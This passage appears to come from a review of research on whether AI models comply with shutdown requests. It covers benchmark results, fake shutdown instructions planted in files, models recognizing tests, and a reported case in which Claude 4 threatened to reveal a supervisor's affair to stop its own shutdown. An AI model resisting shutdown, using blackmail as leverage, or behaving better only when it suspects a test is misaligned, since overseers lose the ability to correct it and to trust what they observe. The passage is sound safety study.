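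On Terminal-Bench, the most common reason for not stopping was suspicion that the request was fake. Most of these answers came from Qwen, which seldom used the signature check. Suspicion can be sensible, since attackers hide instructions in the files that agents read. The researchers planted 32 fake shutdown requests for each model in such files, with no signature to check. Gemini stopped for 26 of them, Grok for 15, GPT-5.6-Sol for 12, Fable 5 for one and Qwen for none. Without a signature to check, a model can score well on obedience by obeying anyone. The same problem arises in the off-switch game when the agent misjudges how reliable the person at the switch is.

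### Whether the theorems apply to these models

The theorems about shutdown describe agents with stable preferences between outcomes. A model whose compliance rises from 7 to 100 per cent after a few added sentences may still have such preferences, because the sentences also contain information about what its user wants. An agent with a fixed utility function that maximized its user's satisfaction would change its behaviour too.

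Other findings are just as ambiguous. Resistance disappeared when the shutdown came after the maths problems and was lowest when the team had cancelled the task. An expected-utility maximizer would behave this way, because staying on is worth little to it once there is nothing left to do, but so would a model with no goal of its own that was trying to reconcile two instructions. *The Veto Variable* calls it an open question whether trained frontier systems represent shutdown as a cost at all. The results therefore neither confirm nor refute the theorems.

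A better test would keep the instructions the same and vary the quantities in the formulas: the value of the unfinished work, how much the model loses by interfering, and the probability that it will be shut down. If resistance began at roughly the threshold the formulas predict, that would be evidence that the model weighs shutdown as a maximizer does.

A commenter on the post about the DeepMind results argued that the models noticed that avoiding shutdown would help them finish, but gave more weight to explicit instructions. The commenter expects training on longer tasks to strengthen the pull towards staying on. One of the researchers replied that following instructions and reasoning about the task at hand explain everything in the data, so the test is no evidence of a general drive for self-preservation. The models' compliance in every run can't settle this disagreement, because it doesn't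 measure how strongly the instructions outweighed any pull towards staying on.

These tests also don't measure whether an agent influences people's decisions to request a shutdown, which is the behaviour most of the theory is about. An agent that talked its operator out of sending the request would count as fully compliant in *ShutdownMod*. Thorstad describes a case closer to the theory, from an experiment that drew attention when Anthropic released the system card (safety report) for Claude 4 in 2025. The model read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

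### Models that recognize a test

A model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Gillen points out that a capable agent can easily pass tests of corrigibility if it knows what they are, so passing them is weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. In the DeepMind study, suspicion may have made Gemini less likely to comply, because avoiding shutdown may have looked like the right answer if it took the shutdown message for a puzzle. Gemini wondered whether the message was part of the real challenge in 33 per cent of the runs in which it didn't comply. The figure was 89 per cent among the smaller number of runs in which it didn't comply despite advance notice.

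*ShutdownMod* used two other models to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from a test. The average was about 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench. The developers' sessions in SWE-chat scored 0.43 before the shutdown request and 0.79 after it, so the request itself made them look much more like tests. Transcripts of real use scored 0.81 with the same judges, so the SWE-chat tests looked no more artificial than ordinary work. These scores are the judges' estimates, and the tested models may have been better or worse at recognizing a test.

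SWE-chat also allows a rough check on whether recognising a test changed the results. Requests early in a session scored 0.85 and requests near the end 0.74, so if models complied mainly because they had spotted a test, they should have complied less often towards the end. Average non-compliance stayed between 1.2 and 1.5 per cent. But Kimi and DeepSeek complied less at the end than at the start and Qwen complied more, so opposite effects may have cancelled out in the average.
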